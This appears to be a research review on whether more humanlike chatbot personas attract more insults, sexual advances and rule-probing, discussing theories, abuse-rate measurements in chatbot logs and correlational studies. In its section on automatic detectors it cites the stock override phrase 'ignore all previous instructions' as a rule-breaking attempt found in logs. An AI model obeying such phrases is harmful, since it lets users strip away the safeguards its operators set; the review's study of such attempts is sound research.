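# Do more humanlike chatbots attract more abuse, sexual advances and probing?

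## How a chatbot's humanlikeness could change the way people treat it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some chatbots answer questions about a phone bill. General assistants such as ChatGPT help with almost anything a user can type, and companion chatbots offer friendship or romance. People sometimes mistreat all of these chatbots by insulting them, propositioning them, or trying to make them break their rules. Whether a more humanlike chatbot attracts more or less of this behaviour is disputed, and the relevant theories make opposite predictions.

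The answer matters to anyone who designs a chatbot's persona, meaning the identity, manner and social role it presents to users. Companies sometimes revise personas under pressure. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users complained so widely that the company restored it for a time and worked to make the newer GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", according to *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025). Added warmth might protect an assistant from insults, but it might also attract sexual remarks that a plainer assistant would not receive. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* takes for granted that insults do not hurt the assistant and considers whether people who abuse machines go on to abuse other people, such as customer service staff. It concludes that the effect is unclear, which gives designers some reason to avoid personas that encourage abuse.

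### Cues, perceptions and behaviours

"Humanlike" can describe a chatbot's design or a user's impression of it. A humanlike cue is a design feature that suggests a person, such as a name, a face, a gender, small talk or an expressed feeling. Perceived humanness is how human a user judges the chatbot to be. Designers can control this perception only through the cues they choose.

Chaves and Gerosa (2020), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, reviewed 56 studies of text chatbots and identified 11 social characteristics that a designer can build in, including manners, emotional intelligence, identity and personality. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can also produce humanlike cues that nobody chose. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, coded 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection of conversations, along with answers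 to 100 prompts that they wrote to bring out humanlike behaviour. They identified 17 kinds of such behaviour, from apologies to claims of autonomy, and noted that it can come from training data as well as from deliberate design. Their broad scheme counts even a sentence that opens "As an AI language model, I" as self-referential language, so by that standard leaving out a name and a face would not remove every humanlike cue.

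According to *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, two people talking to the same chatbot may disagree about whether it has a mind. A user can also respond to a chatbot socially while knowing that it is a computer. So an experiment that changes a humanlike cue must also measure users' perceptions to show how the cue worked. Designers can't learn which feature to change from a survey that measures only perception.

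Bad treatment of chatbots, or boundary testing, also needs to be divided into types: verbal abuse (insults, threats, degrading remarks and swearing at the chatbot), sexual advances toward a chatbot not offered for that purpose, and probing, which means trying to find out what the chatbot is, what it can do, or whether it will break its rules or character. A single cue could affect these differently. A woman's name, for example, might draw sexual advances but have no effect on probing, because flirting needs someone to flirt with, while a user looking for a loophole in an assistant's rules may not care who or what it pretends to be.

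### The media equation

The most influential theory in this area suggests that people will be polite to chatbots. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people treat computers and other media by the social rules they apply to people, and called this the media equation. Later researchers often call it CASA, short for Computers Are Social Actors. In one of Reeves and Nass's examples, you would probably be kinder about a book if its author asked for your opinion than if a stranger did. They reported that people show the same courtesy to a computer that asks about itself.

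*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the original study, published in 1994. Each participant sat at a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture and then set a 12-question test. The computer told every participant that the same eight answers were right and praised its own teaching as it did so. The participant then rated the session on adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly", either on that computer or on an identical one in the next room. The experimenters made the computer as impersonal as they could, giving it no face or voice and having it refer to itself as "this computer" and never as "I".

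Participants who entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them gave it an average of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who went next door to rate it. Their ratings also varied less, which the original researchers took as a sign of white lies. Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved in richly social ways, so the brain responds automatically to anything that gives off similar signals. On this account, neither experience with computers nor knowing that they feel nothing should make any difference.

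Heyselaar tested that claim with the same script and a much larger sample, 132 participants where the original comparison had ten in each group. Both groups gave an average of 5.7, and the spread of their answers did not differ either. Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer showing any social behaviour was a novelty in the early 1990s, while desktop computers were ordinary by 2022. Heyselaar also suggests that participants who are used to cloud storage may have assumed the two machines were connected, and so been polite in both rooms. This can't be ruled out from the averages, since both are close to the 5.6 that the original researchers interpreted as politeness. But the original gap could also have been due to chance, because groups of ten are so small.

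Other results make the novelty explanation look incomplete. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, gave 25 people tasks on handheld organisers or a smartphone. None of them had used a handheld organiser before, yet they showed no politeness, listing fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. How well a person had performed with the device seemed to explain their attitude much better than whether it was in the room. The replication record of Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), *Are People Polite to Computers?*, contains one attempt, a conceptual replication with robots, which failed.

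Other studies compare computers with people directly. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they took to be human than a computer interviewer. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used a structured text conversation to challenge the view that talking with a program resembles talking with a person. More recently, *One size fits all?* adapted a psychological test of everyday considerateness for use with robots, and participants did not show robots the consideration that people show one another.

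It is hard to say how far any of this applies to current assistants. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges the failed desktop replication but argues that the media equation should still hold for chatbots, because they are an emerging technology and give far richer social cues than a 1990s desktop. This expectation is reasonable, but it is not a finding, and if novelty produces the effect, the effect should fade as assistants become ordinary.

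Conversation logs show that users are sometimes polite to chatbots. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), use of "please" rose steeply after the opening message and then fell, while thanks became more common up to about the fourth turn and often ended the conversation. Users rarely apologised. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues in which politeness declined faster over a conversation with AI than it does between people. Users seem to bring some of their social habits to a chatbot, but to drop them more easily than they do with people.

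In its original, strong version, the media equation holds that even a faceless desktop computer triggers the full range of social rules. If so, a name and a warm tone should make little difference to how people treat a chatbot, which limits the theory's use for persona design. A weaker version, in which richer social cues trigger stronger norms, does predict that a more humanlike chatbot will receive less abuse. Even then, the norms would be those people follow in practice, and people are often rude to call centre staff.

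### Perceived minds and moral concern

A second reason to expect better treatment is moral. Mind perception means crediting something with the capacity to think, plan or feel. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes two dimensions of it, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and exert self-control, and experience is the capacity to feel emotions, pain, hunger or fear. People rate adult humans high on both but usually credit machines with some agency and no experience.

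*Robots with Display Screens* reports that earlier research links perceived experience with moral rights and perceived agency with moral responsibility. A chatbot that expresses hurt or pleasure might therefore gain some protection from abuse, if users believe it. One that seems clever and deliberate but unfeeling might get no protection and still be blamed when something goes wrong. On this view, "more humanlike" is too coarse a description, and a designer would need to know whether each cue suggests experience or agency.

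*Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018) offers some support, though it studied virtual robots rather than chatbots. The less mind participants attributed to a robot, the more aggressive their verbal responses were. The robot's humanlikeness did not predict aggression by itself. This is what one would expect if people's perception of a robot matters more than the cues behind it. But the link between perceived mind and aggression is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because people who have just insulted a robot have a motive to decide that it had no mind.

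There is good evidence that the way a robot is treated can change how people perceive it. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that people thought a robot more capable of feeling pain after seeing someone harm it. They found no evidence that a robot's ability to detect and simulate emotions altered this effect. The participants watched the harm rather than inflicting it, so the finding does not explain the correlation among the bullied robots. But it does mean that when a study measures perceived mind after the abuse, it will be hard to tell whether the perception or the abuse came first.

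### Reasons to expect more abuse

Seeming to have a mind can also make a chatbot a more appealing target. An insult is an attempt to hurt or humiliate, and there is little satisfaction in humiliating something that cannot notice. People do swear at cars, but *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* explains that, on the media-equation view, swearing at an AI assistant is a different act because the assistant can mimic human intelligence. The same reasoning applies to flirting, which is pointless without a partner who might respond. If this reasoning is right, a more humanlike persona should draw more insults and sexual advances, even when the chatbot is working perfectly.

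Both effects could exist at once. The same expression of feeling might stop a considerate user and encourage one who enjoys provoking people. The average over all users could then show no change even though the two groups behaved more differently than before.

De Angeli and Carpenter, in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, proposed a different source of hostility after studying logs of Jabberwacky, an entertainment chatbot that learned its lines from its users and therefore often claimed to be human. They drew on the idea in social psychology that people have several identities, as individuals, as members of groups and as human beings, and that context determines which is active. They argued that talking to a machine makes the human identity active, and that because people tend to degrade those outside the group they currently identify with, abusing the machine is a way for users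 to set themselves apart from it. They also saw an unequal relationship in the conversations, with the user as master and the chatbot as slave, and suggested that abuse may be the norm in such a relationship.

This account may also help explain probing. In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) found that Jabberwacky's users had a persistent need to establish who was human and who was the machine, and were curious to test its abilities. The researchers concluded that the media equation may need qualifying, since people treated the chatbot as something "not quite an object yet not quite human".

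If users are defending a boundary between humans and machines, a chatbot's claim to be human should provoke them more than its friendliness or its name. Jabberwacky is a poor test of this because it also contradicted itself, and users tended to call it a liar when it did. This makes it hard to separate annoyance at the errors from annoyance at the claim in the logs. Current assistants may provoke less of this reaction. When Karami and colleagues asked language models directly about their inner states, the models often answered with disclaimers about consciousness or emotion.

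### Expectations and failure

A simpler cause of abuse is that the chatbot did not work. Dollard and colleagues proposed in 1939 that frustration leads to aggression. A later review, *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), limits their main proposition to hostile aggression that follows when something interferes with a goal a person wants and expects to reach. The interference need not be unfair or personal. In the review's revised model, the more unpleasant a frustration feels, the more it inclines a person to aggression.

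Chaves and Gerosa warn that overly humanised chatbots raise users' expectations. A user who meets a chatbot with a name, a portrait and an easy manner may assume that it can solve problems as a competent employee would. These cues do harm only when the chatbot fails, because the gap between what the user expected and got is then wider than it would have been with a plain menu of options.

In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) analysed data from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments. They found that a humanlike customer service chatbot lowered satisfaction among customers who were already angry when they arrived, while customers who were not angry slightly preferred it. They traced the harm to inflated expectations of the chatbot's effectiveness, which it then failed to meet. Angry people have the greatest need for a good outcome, and they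 are also readier to blame and punish.

Many dissatisfied customers simply leave rather than become abusive, so these findings about satisfaction make the expectation account of aggression plausible but don't confirm it. The error experiments by Brendel and colleagues address this gap. The account also does little to explain sexual advances, which don't obviously follow from disappointment with a chatbot's service.

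### Disinhibition and the rival predictions

Online disinhibition can explain why abuse is so common without any of these mechanisms. *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* defines it as a lowering of people's behavioural inhibitions online. It can lead to verbal attacks, but also to generosity and self-disclosure. A person typing to a chatbot is usually alone, can't see anyone's face, and doesn't have to fear a reply from the target's friends.

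De Angeli and Carpenter noticed that abuse was milder and rarer when those conditions changed. They compared spontaneous conversations with an earlier study of theirs, in which people talked to a chatbot for a week and knew that they would hand in their logs. Laboratory experiments may understate abuse for the same reason.

Disinhibition applies about equally to a chatbot called Emma and one called Support Assistant. It can explain a high level of abuse toward chatbots in general, but it gives no reason to expect a difference between two text personas that people use under the same conditions. An animated face that seems to make eye contact with the user might be an exception.

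The table sets out what each mechanism predicts and the kind of result that would distinguish it from the others.

| Mechanism | Prediction for a more humanlike persona | Telling result |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms carry over | Less abuse | Cues reduce abuse even among users who deny that the chatbot has a mind |
| Perceived mind brings moral concern | Less abuse | The reduction appears only where users credit the chatbot with feeling |
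| A humanlike target gives insults and flirting a point | More abuse and more sexual advances | The increase appears even when the chatbot makes no mistakes |
| Cues raise expectations | More abuse after a failure, little change otherwise | Persona matters only when the chatbot fails |
| Users assert superiority | More abuse and more probing of identity when the chatbot claims to be human | A friendly persona that admits to being a machine escapes the increase |
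| Disinhibition | High abuse for every persona, with no difference between them | Abuse changes with anonymity and observation, and not with persona |

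## Defining and counting abuse, sexual remarks and probing

The rival predictions all concern rates, so testing them requires measuring how often users behave in these ways. A researcher has to decide which behaviours to count, and whether to count them by word, by turn (one message from the user), by conversation or by user. The researcher then needs a detector, such as a word list, a team of human coders or a trained classifier, and a check that it agrees with people's judgement. The count also has to exclude sexual role-play that the product permits. Each of these decisions can change the result several-fold.

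### Deciding what counts

Words such as "hostility" and "toxicity" cover several behaviours. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) distinguishes insults and threats aimed at the assistant from pressure to break its rules and from requests for sexual, violent or hateful text. Insults and threats are verbal abuse, and pressure to break rules is a form of probing. A request for a gory story is usually neither, because the user only wants the text.

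Some messages fit two categories. In *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?*, De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people to choose the best replies to messages that included "What is your gender?", which an earlier scheme by Cercas Curry and Rieser classes as sexual harassment. The evaluators preferred a voice assistant's existing neutral reply to the researchers' firmer ones only for that question, possibly because they did not see it as harassment. A coder could reasonably class the question as probing, since someone might ask it simply to find out what they are talking to.

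Whether a sexual message counts as an advance also depends on the product. A message that is an unwelcome advance to an airline's chatbot may be ordinary use of a companion chatbot. The operator's rules can also change. *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes how the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play and then reversed course after users objected. A count of "sexual advances" based on what Replika permitted would have risen and then fallen, even if users had sent the same messages throughout. Comparing rates over time therefore requires a record of the product's rules at each date.

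### One day of Jabberwacky conversations

The best-known early figures come from the entertainment chatbot Jabberwacky. De Angeli and Carpenter examined its log for 22 November 2004, which recorded 716 accesses to the dialogue page. They deleted 200 entries with no conversation attached and selected 146 of the remaining 516, each from a different internet address. The sample included all 103 conversations with more than 20 user inputs and a random 43 of the shorter ones. They then dropped ten that were mainly in languages other than English. Of the remaining 136, 14 were mainly about hard-core sex.

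Fourteen of the 136 conversations, or 10.3%, were mainly about sex, which the researchers gave as 11%. This is not the rate for all of that day's Jabberwacky conversations, because the sample contained every conversation of more than 20 inputs but only about one in ten of the shorter ones. The rate for the whole day is more likely to be above 11% than below it, because the sexual conversations tended to be short. They averaged 10 turns, against 41 for the whole sample, so at most six of them can have passed 20 inputs, and at least eight must have come from the 43 short conversations. If the short conversations that the researchers left out were similar, at least 16% of the day's conversations were mainly about sex, though this estimate is rough because it scales up from a handful of cases.

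Counting by turn gives a much smaller figure, a little over 2%. Fourteen conversations of 10 turns make about 140 turns, out of nearly 6,000 that users typed in the whole sample. Neither figure is a rate per user, because the log identified internet addresses, and one person can use several addresses while several people can share one.

The other widely cited result is that abusive language made up about 10% of "stems". A stem is the root of a word, so "insult" and "insulting" count as one. De Angeli and Carpenter found 2,625 different stems, kept those that occurred at least ten times, and removed auxiliary verbs and anything that could not be a noun, verb or adjective. This left 147 stems, of which roughly 15 were insulting or sexual. A stem that occurred ten times counts as much as "like", which occurred 189 times, so the percentage is a share of the common stems and doesn't mean that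 one word in ten was abusive.

Counted as a share of words, the result would be very different. The paper gives frequencies for seven offensive or sexual stems, led by a common swear word (70 uses) and "sex" (39). Together, the seven stems occurred 180 times in a corpus of nearly 60,000 words, or about 0.3%. Other abusive words would raise that share, but the paper does not total them. De Angeli and Brahnam later described the result as 10% of "the total stems in the corpus", which is even easier to misread.

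De Angeli and Carpenter based their master-and-slave reading on exchanges such as one in which a user called Jabberwacky a slave, ordered it to give its name, and became angrier when it did not. The users' vocabulary also fits De Angeli and Brahnam's description of chatbots as "not quite an object yet not quite human". Users called the chatbot a liar 22 times, which assumes it meant to deceive them, but they also called it stupid, often to stress that it was only a program.

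### Human coders and the ConvAbuse labels

Word counts ignore context, and people can swear without insulting anyone. For *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), human coders read each user's message together with the turns just before it. The data came from three systems that predate large language models. Alana v2 was a social chatbot that people spoke to through Amazon's Alexa. CarbonBot, on Facebook Messenger, tried to persuade people to buy carbon offsets for their flights. The third was an online version of ELIZA, a rule-based program that imitates a psychotherapist.

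The coders were eight gender studies students, and at least three of them judged each of the 6,837 examples. They began with a score from +1 to −3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +1 | Not abusive |
| 0 | Ambiguous or unclear |
| −1 | Impolite or mildly offensive |
| −2 | Insulting or aggressive |
| −3 | A strong attack, or open incitement to hatred or violence |

They then recorded whether the target was the system, another person or a group, and whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. Finally, they assigned each message one or more of eight types of abuse, including sexual harassment, sexism and attacks on intelligence.

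The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.84 for sexual harassment and 0.69 for whether a message was abusive at all, but only 0.46 for severity and 0.26 for whether abuse was explicit or implicit. For example, coders disagreed over whether "wtf" was explicit abuse or an ordinary expression of surprise. Conclusions about how much sexual harassment there was are therefore more reliable than conclusions about how severe the abuse was.

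Cercas Curry and colleagues kept every coder's label instead of a single verdict for each example, so their collection has two overall rates of abuse. At least one coder found abuse in 27% of examples, but only 20% of all labels recorded abuse, because coders often disagreed about the same example. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), later studies reduced the severity scale to two categories, abuse and no abuse. This makes the data easier to use but puts a mildly rude remark in the same category as a threat.

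Abusive labels made up 27.2% of the total for Alana v2 and 21.2% for ELIZA, both social chatbots, and 6.7% for CarbonBot, a sales bot. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers sampled the logs differently. They searched the Alana and ELIZA logs with lists of profanities and hate terms, and deliberately drew part of their sample from conversations full of those words. They labelled all of CarbonBot's smaller log. Only the CarbonBot figure therefore resembles a natural rate, and even that comes from people who knew the bot was recording them. Earlier work that Cercas Curry and colleagues cite put abuse at between 5% and 30% of what users said, a range too wide to serve as a benchmark.

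The collection is more useful for showing what kinds of abuse these systems received. The system itself was the target in 92% of cases. About 40% of the abuse was sexual harassment, 19% was sexism and 12% attacked the system's intelligence. Racism and other kinds were rare.

### Automatic detectors on language-model logs

Studies of large language models rely on software to flag abuse, sexual remarks and probing, because nobody can read a million conversations. Researchers measure how well the software works by its precision, the share of flagged items that are genuine, and its recall, the share of genuine items that it flags. Multiplying the number of flagged items by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of the true total.

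Zeng and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of how the choice of detector affects the measured rate of abuse. They examined 777,453 English conversations, containing about 1.5 million user turns, from a public log called LMSYS-Chat-1M. The log covers 25 models from April to August 2023. Most of its users were trying out the models, many of them on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. The researchers used a word list to search each turn for eight kinds of mistreatment, including insults, threats and attempts to override the model's rules. They compared the results with the labels OpenAI's moderation classifier had given the same turns.

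At first sight the word list and the classifier's harassment and hate labels agree very well, since they match on 97% of turns. But nearly all turns are innocent, so any two detectors that seldom flag anything will match most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the detectors match, and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each flags a turn. In this log p_o is about 0.972 and p_e about 0.968, so kappa is only 0.12.

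The mismatch arises because the moderation classifier detects toxic content. It doesn't flag an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, which is an attempt to break the rules but contains nothing toxic. A request for a racist joke is toxic, even though the user isn't attacking the assistant. The researchers audited turns that only the harassment labels had picked out and found that just 8.1% were aimed at the assistant.

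These errors greatly affect the headline figure. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of turns and 6.82% of conversations. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to judge samples of the flagged turns and found that 82% of the rule-breaking flags were genuine, but only 30% of the insult flags and 12% of the profanity flags. When they corrected for precision and left out general sexual and violent content, the rate fell to 0.90% of turns. That figure still covers more than insults, because about half of the word list's genuine hits were coercion or sexual solicitation.

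Recall is the weaker part of the estimate. A human reader checked 29 turns that neither detector flagged and judged four to be missed cases. If those 29 turns were typical, the missed cases would outnumber all the flagged ones. The sample is too small to establish that, but it does mean that 0.90% should not be treated as an upper limit.

Repetition also complicates the count, because people paste in prompts they found elsewhere. The word list flagged 6,403 turns as attempts to override the rules, but these contained only 2,199 different texts. Timing also differs by category. Attempts to coerce the model fell from 1.14% of opening turns to 0.53% of second turns, while insults, threats and similar hostility rose from 0.84% at the start to 1.25% by the twelfth turn. A sample of only opening messages would therefore contain more probing than abuse, and a sample of only later messages would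 contain less.

### Why published rates differ

Logs of language-model chatbots contain a great deal of sexual text, but most of it may not be directed at the chatbot. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied 573,453 English conversations from the WildChat log, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. They classified 10% of the conversations as sexually explicit, and 17% contained at least one turn that an automatic tool had labelled toxic. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the log, found that sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

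About 90% of the explicit conversations in Gupta and colleagues' data were also requests for fiction, a category that includes erotica, fan fiction and role-play. Some of the role-play may have cast the chatbot as a sexual partner, but a person who asks for an erotic story about other characters is not making a sexual advance to ChatGPT. The estimate that 10% of conversations were explicit also needs correcting for the detector's errors. The detector had a precision of 84% and a recall of 69% on 300 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 12%, which may still be low because the detector covered only the first three exchanges of each conversation.

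*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared through public links. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user turns. The paper compares this with earlier figures of 6.05% for WildChat and 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M. People are unlikely to publish their most embarrassing chats, which would lower ShareChat's rate. WildChat required no account, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited material.

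Even the ranking of products can depend on the detector. OpenAI's tool gave Claude's users the second-lowest rate of toxic turns among the five chatbots (2.7%) and Grok's users the highest (4.0%). Another tool, Detoxify, gave Claude's users the highest rate (5.6%). The Claude sample contained only 946 conversations, so chance may account for some of the reversal. But a designer who compared two personas with only one of these tools could easily pick the wrong persona.

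Developers' figures are much lower. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) put romantic and sexual role-play at under 0.1% of conversations on Claude.ai. Its analysts had first removed requests for written content, such as stories, and then any role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) also limits sexual role-play to conversations with detailed descriptions of sexual acts. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage such conversations, so a user who makes a crude proposition, gets a refusal and leaves would not be counted. The 0.1% therefore measures sustained role-play, and the rate of sexual advances could be considerably higher.

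United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites a usage study in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. These shares don't measure abuse, because an insult can occur under any topic. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation and is reported without the number of active accounts, so it doesn't give a rate of abuse either.

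Companion chatbots need a separate comparison, and counts for them often come from what users say in public. *Me and My Bot* found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of Reddit posts about relationships with companion chatbots. The paper warns that this measures what people choose to post about, which may differ greatly from what they do in private. Some of the forums also ban explicit material.

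Surveys produce the highest figures because they usually ask whether a person has ever done something. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. In a poll of 2,000 American adults, 15% of men and 8% of women said they had had flirty conversations with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (Fike, 2026, *Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals*).

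A third of users can insult a chatbot at least once even if very few turns are abusive. If every user has a one in 1,000 chance of insulting the chatbot on any given turn, only 0.1% of turns would be abusive. The chance of getting through 400 turns without an insult is 0.999 to the power of 400, or about 67%, so about a third of users would have insulted it at least once by then.

### When a few users dominate the log

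A small group of users can produce most of a log. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When they kept only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the log to 7.1%. Anthropic avoided this problem in its study of Claude, where no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user. Zeng and colleagues could not calculate a rate per user because LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers.

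This could mislead a designer. Suppose a company randomly assigns 800 users to a plain or humanlike persona and logs 1,000 conversations.

| | Plain persona | Humanlike persona |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 400 |
| Conversations | 500 | 500 |
| User turns | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Abusive users | 40 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| Abusive conversations | 40 (8%) | 50 (10%) |
| Abusive turns | 80 (1.6%) | 250 (5%) |

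Each of the 40 people who abused the plain persona sent two insults. Of the 20 who abused the humanlike persona, 17 sent two insults each, and the other three each sent 72 over 11 conversations.

The humanlike persona halved the share of users who were abusive but tripled the share of turns that were abusive. The per-user rate is the better guide to how many people a persona provokes, while the company can use the per-turn rate to estimate how many abusive messages its systems will have to handle.

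The rise in the per-turn rate depends entirely on three people. If they typed 330 turns between them, leaving them out would cut the humanlike persona's rate to 0.7%, less than half the plain persona's. The increase would be highly significant in a statistical test that treated all 10,000 turns as independent, even though chance could just as easily have assigned those three people to the plain persona. An analyst can avoid this mistake by drawing many new samples of users from the log, keeping each person's turns together, and measuring how much the difference between the personas varies across samples.

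## What surveys and conversation logs show about humanlikeness and abuse

Several researchers have looked for a link between humanlikeness and abuse in existing conversations or users' reports. None of them randomly assigned users to more or less humanlike chatbots, so a link could have several causes. In most of the links they found, more humanlikeness went with more abuse, but they defined both terms differently from study to study.

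### Humanlike behaviour in Cleverbot conversations

Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) came closest to measuring the link directly. They collected 283 of users' conversations with Cleverbot, an entertainment chatbot. Users made more aggressive and more sexual comments when Cleverbot behaved in a more humanlike way. The researchers assessed the chatbot's behaviour and didn't ask users for their impressions, so the finding is about humanlike cues, not how human Cleverbot seemed to users.

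Everyone in this study used the same product and only the conversations varied, so differences in name, interface or advertising can't explain the result. But the users helped to shape those conversations, and Keijsers and colleagues warned that they had manipulated nothing and could not infer causes.

Their outcome was a count of comments, and for their methods they cite guides to Krippendorff's alpha, to a word-counting program called LIWC, and to Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. In its simplest form, the model is:

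log(expected number of abusive comments) = a + b × humanlikeness

If the coefficient b were 0.2, each extra point of humanlikeness would multiply the expected number of abusive comments by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The paper also cites a guide to stepwise selection, in which software adds and removes predictors until the model fits well. This method tends to produce estimates that are too large, because predictors that look strong by chance are more likely to stay in the model.

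Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015) compared 100 instant messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations between people and the chatbot Cleverbot. People sent Cleverbot more messages than they sent each other, but their messages were shorter, with a poorer vocabulary and more profanity. This seems at first to suggest that a more humanlike chatbot would get less abuse.

Chatbots can receive more abuse than people even if humanlikeness increases abuse, because people differ from chatbots in other ways too. A person can take offence, answer back or end a friendship, while even the most convincing chatbot can do little to the user. Suppose that one in every 100 messages to other people is abusive, compared with three in 100 to a clumsy chatbot and six in 100 to a lifelike one. Both chatbots then receive more abuse than people, and the more humanlike one receives the most. Abuse could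 rise with humanlikeness as long as users face no consequences, and fall only when they believe that a real person is reading.

Hill and colleagues' result fits the idea that people are less inhibited with a machine, but it can't show which kind of machine they abuse more, partly because profanity is a poor measure of abuse.

### What users report

Surveys can reach people whose conversations are private. For *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction* (2021), Park, Jang and colleagues asked a national sample of 645 people about swearing and using offensive language with chatbots. Those who perceived chatbots as more humanlike were more likely to use offensive words about acquaintances they disliked, racial or ethnic groups, and political parties.

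Under the ConvAbuse scheme, coders would record those targets as other people or groups, not as the chatbot. A user who complains to a chatbot about a hateful colleague is treating it as a listener, and people tend to say such things to someone they expect to understand. So the survey supports the claim that people speak more freely to a chatbot that seems human, but it is weak evidence that they insult such a chatbot more.

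Xi, Yu and Ji (2024), in *Enhancing or impeding?*, studied aggression among 1,000 users of language-model chatbots in China. Their survey is more relevant to current assistants, and it distinguishes between kinds of perceived humanness. Users who saw their chatbot as competent and rational were less aggressive, while those who saw it as empathetic and moral were more aggressive. The researchers attributed both results to identity threat, here the feeling that a chatbot encroaches on what makes people distinctive, which was weaker when users saw the chatbot as competent and stronger when they saw it as empathetic.

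This fits poorly with the theory that a chatbot gains moral protection by seeming to feel, which predicts that perceived empathy reduces aggression. It fits better with De Angeli and Carpenter's idea that users abuse a machine to assert their superiority over it. Xi and colleagues also found that the harmful effect of identity threat was weaker among users who thought their chatbot had economic value, and stronger among those who valued it emotionally. If that is right, users might be more hostile to the same warm persona when they use it as a confidant than when they use it for work.

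The competence result has a simpler explanation than identity threat. People probably judge a chatbot competent when it has done what they asked, and they then have less reason to lose their temper.

Xi and colleagues used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates a chain of relationships at once. The researcher chooses the direction of each link, and data from a single survey often can't show whether that choice was right. Suppose perceived empathy has a correlation of 0.5 with identity threat, and identity threat has a correlation of 0.4 with aggression. If empathy causes threat, threat causes aggression, and nothing else connects them, then empathy and aggression should have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The correlation should also be 0.2 if aggression causes threat and threat changes how empathetic the chatbot seems, or if the threat is a general feeling about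 technology that causes both of the others. A survey result of 0.2 would therefore fit all three explanations equally well.

### Whether the abuse came first

Reverse causation is a particular problem with Cleverbot, which Edwards (2021) describes as a system that matches patterns and replies with text from previous users. When someone insults Cleverbot, it may reply with something an earlier user typed in a similar exchange, such as an indignant denial or an insult in return. Such a reply can sound very human because a human wrote it, so the abuse could lead to a high score for humanlikeness. Sexual comments could have the same effect by prompting flirtatious lines from earlier users, whereas a dull question might prompt a vague or irrelevant reply.

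Newer chatbots adapt to the user, though they don't look up old messages. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found no significant difference between users' and companion chatbots' scores for harassment or sexual content in their conversations, which suggests that each side tends to match the other.

Abuse can also push the correlation in the other direction. *Exploring the influence of user characteristics on verbal aggression towards social chatbots* (Chin and Yi, 2025) followed 33 people who used a chatbot on Telegram for ten days. Using offensive language toward the chatbot lowered their opinion of its abilities, helpfulness and likability. The sample is small, and the researchers measured opinions of quality rather than humanness. But if abuse also makes a chatbot seem less human, a later survey could find that abusers see their chatbots as less human, even when a humanlike persona provoked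 the abuse.

This may help reconcile the Cleverbot result with *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, in which people who attributed less mind to a robot were more aggressive toward it. The Cleverbot researchers scored what the chatbot did, while the robot researchers measured what participants thought. Abuse could make Cleverbot's replies livelier and also lead users to attribute less mind to whatever they are abusing, in which case the two studies would find correlations in opposite directions.

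A researcher could partly test whether humanlike replies lead to abuse by scoring only the replies Cleverbot gave before the first insult and checking whether those scores predict that an insult will follow. Later abuse cannot have made the earlier replies more humanlike. The user's tone might still have influenced them, since people often become irritable before they become abusive, so the researcher would also need to compare conversations that had been equally friendly up to that point.

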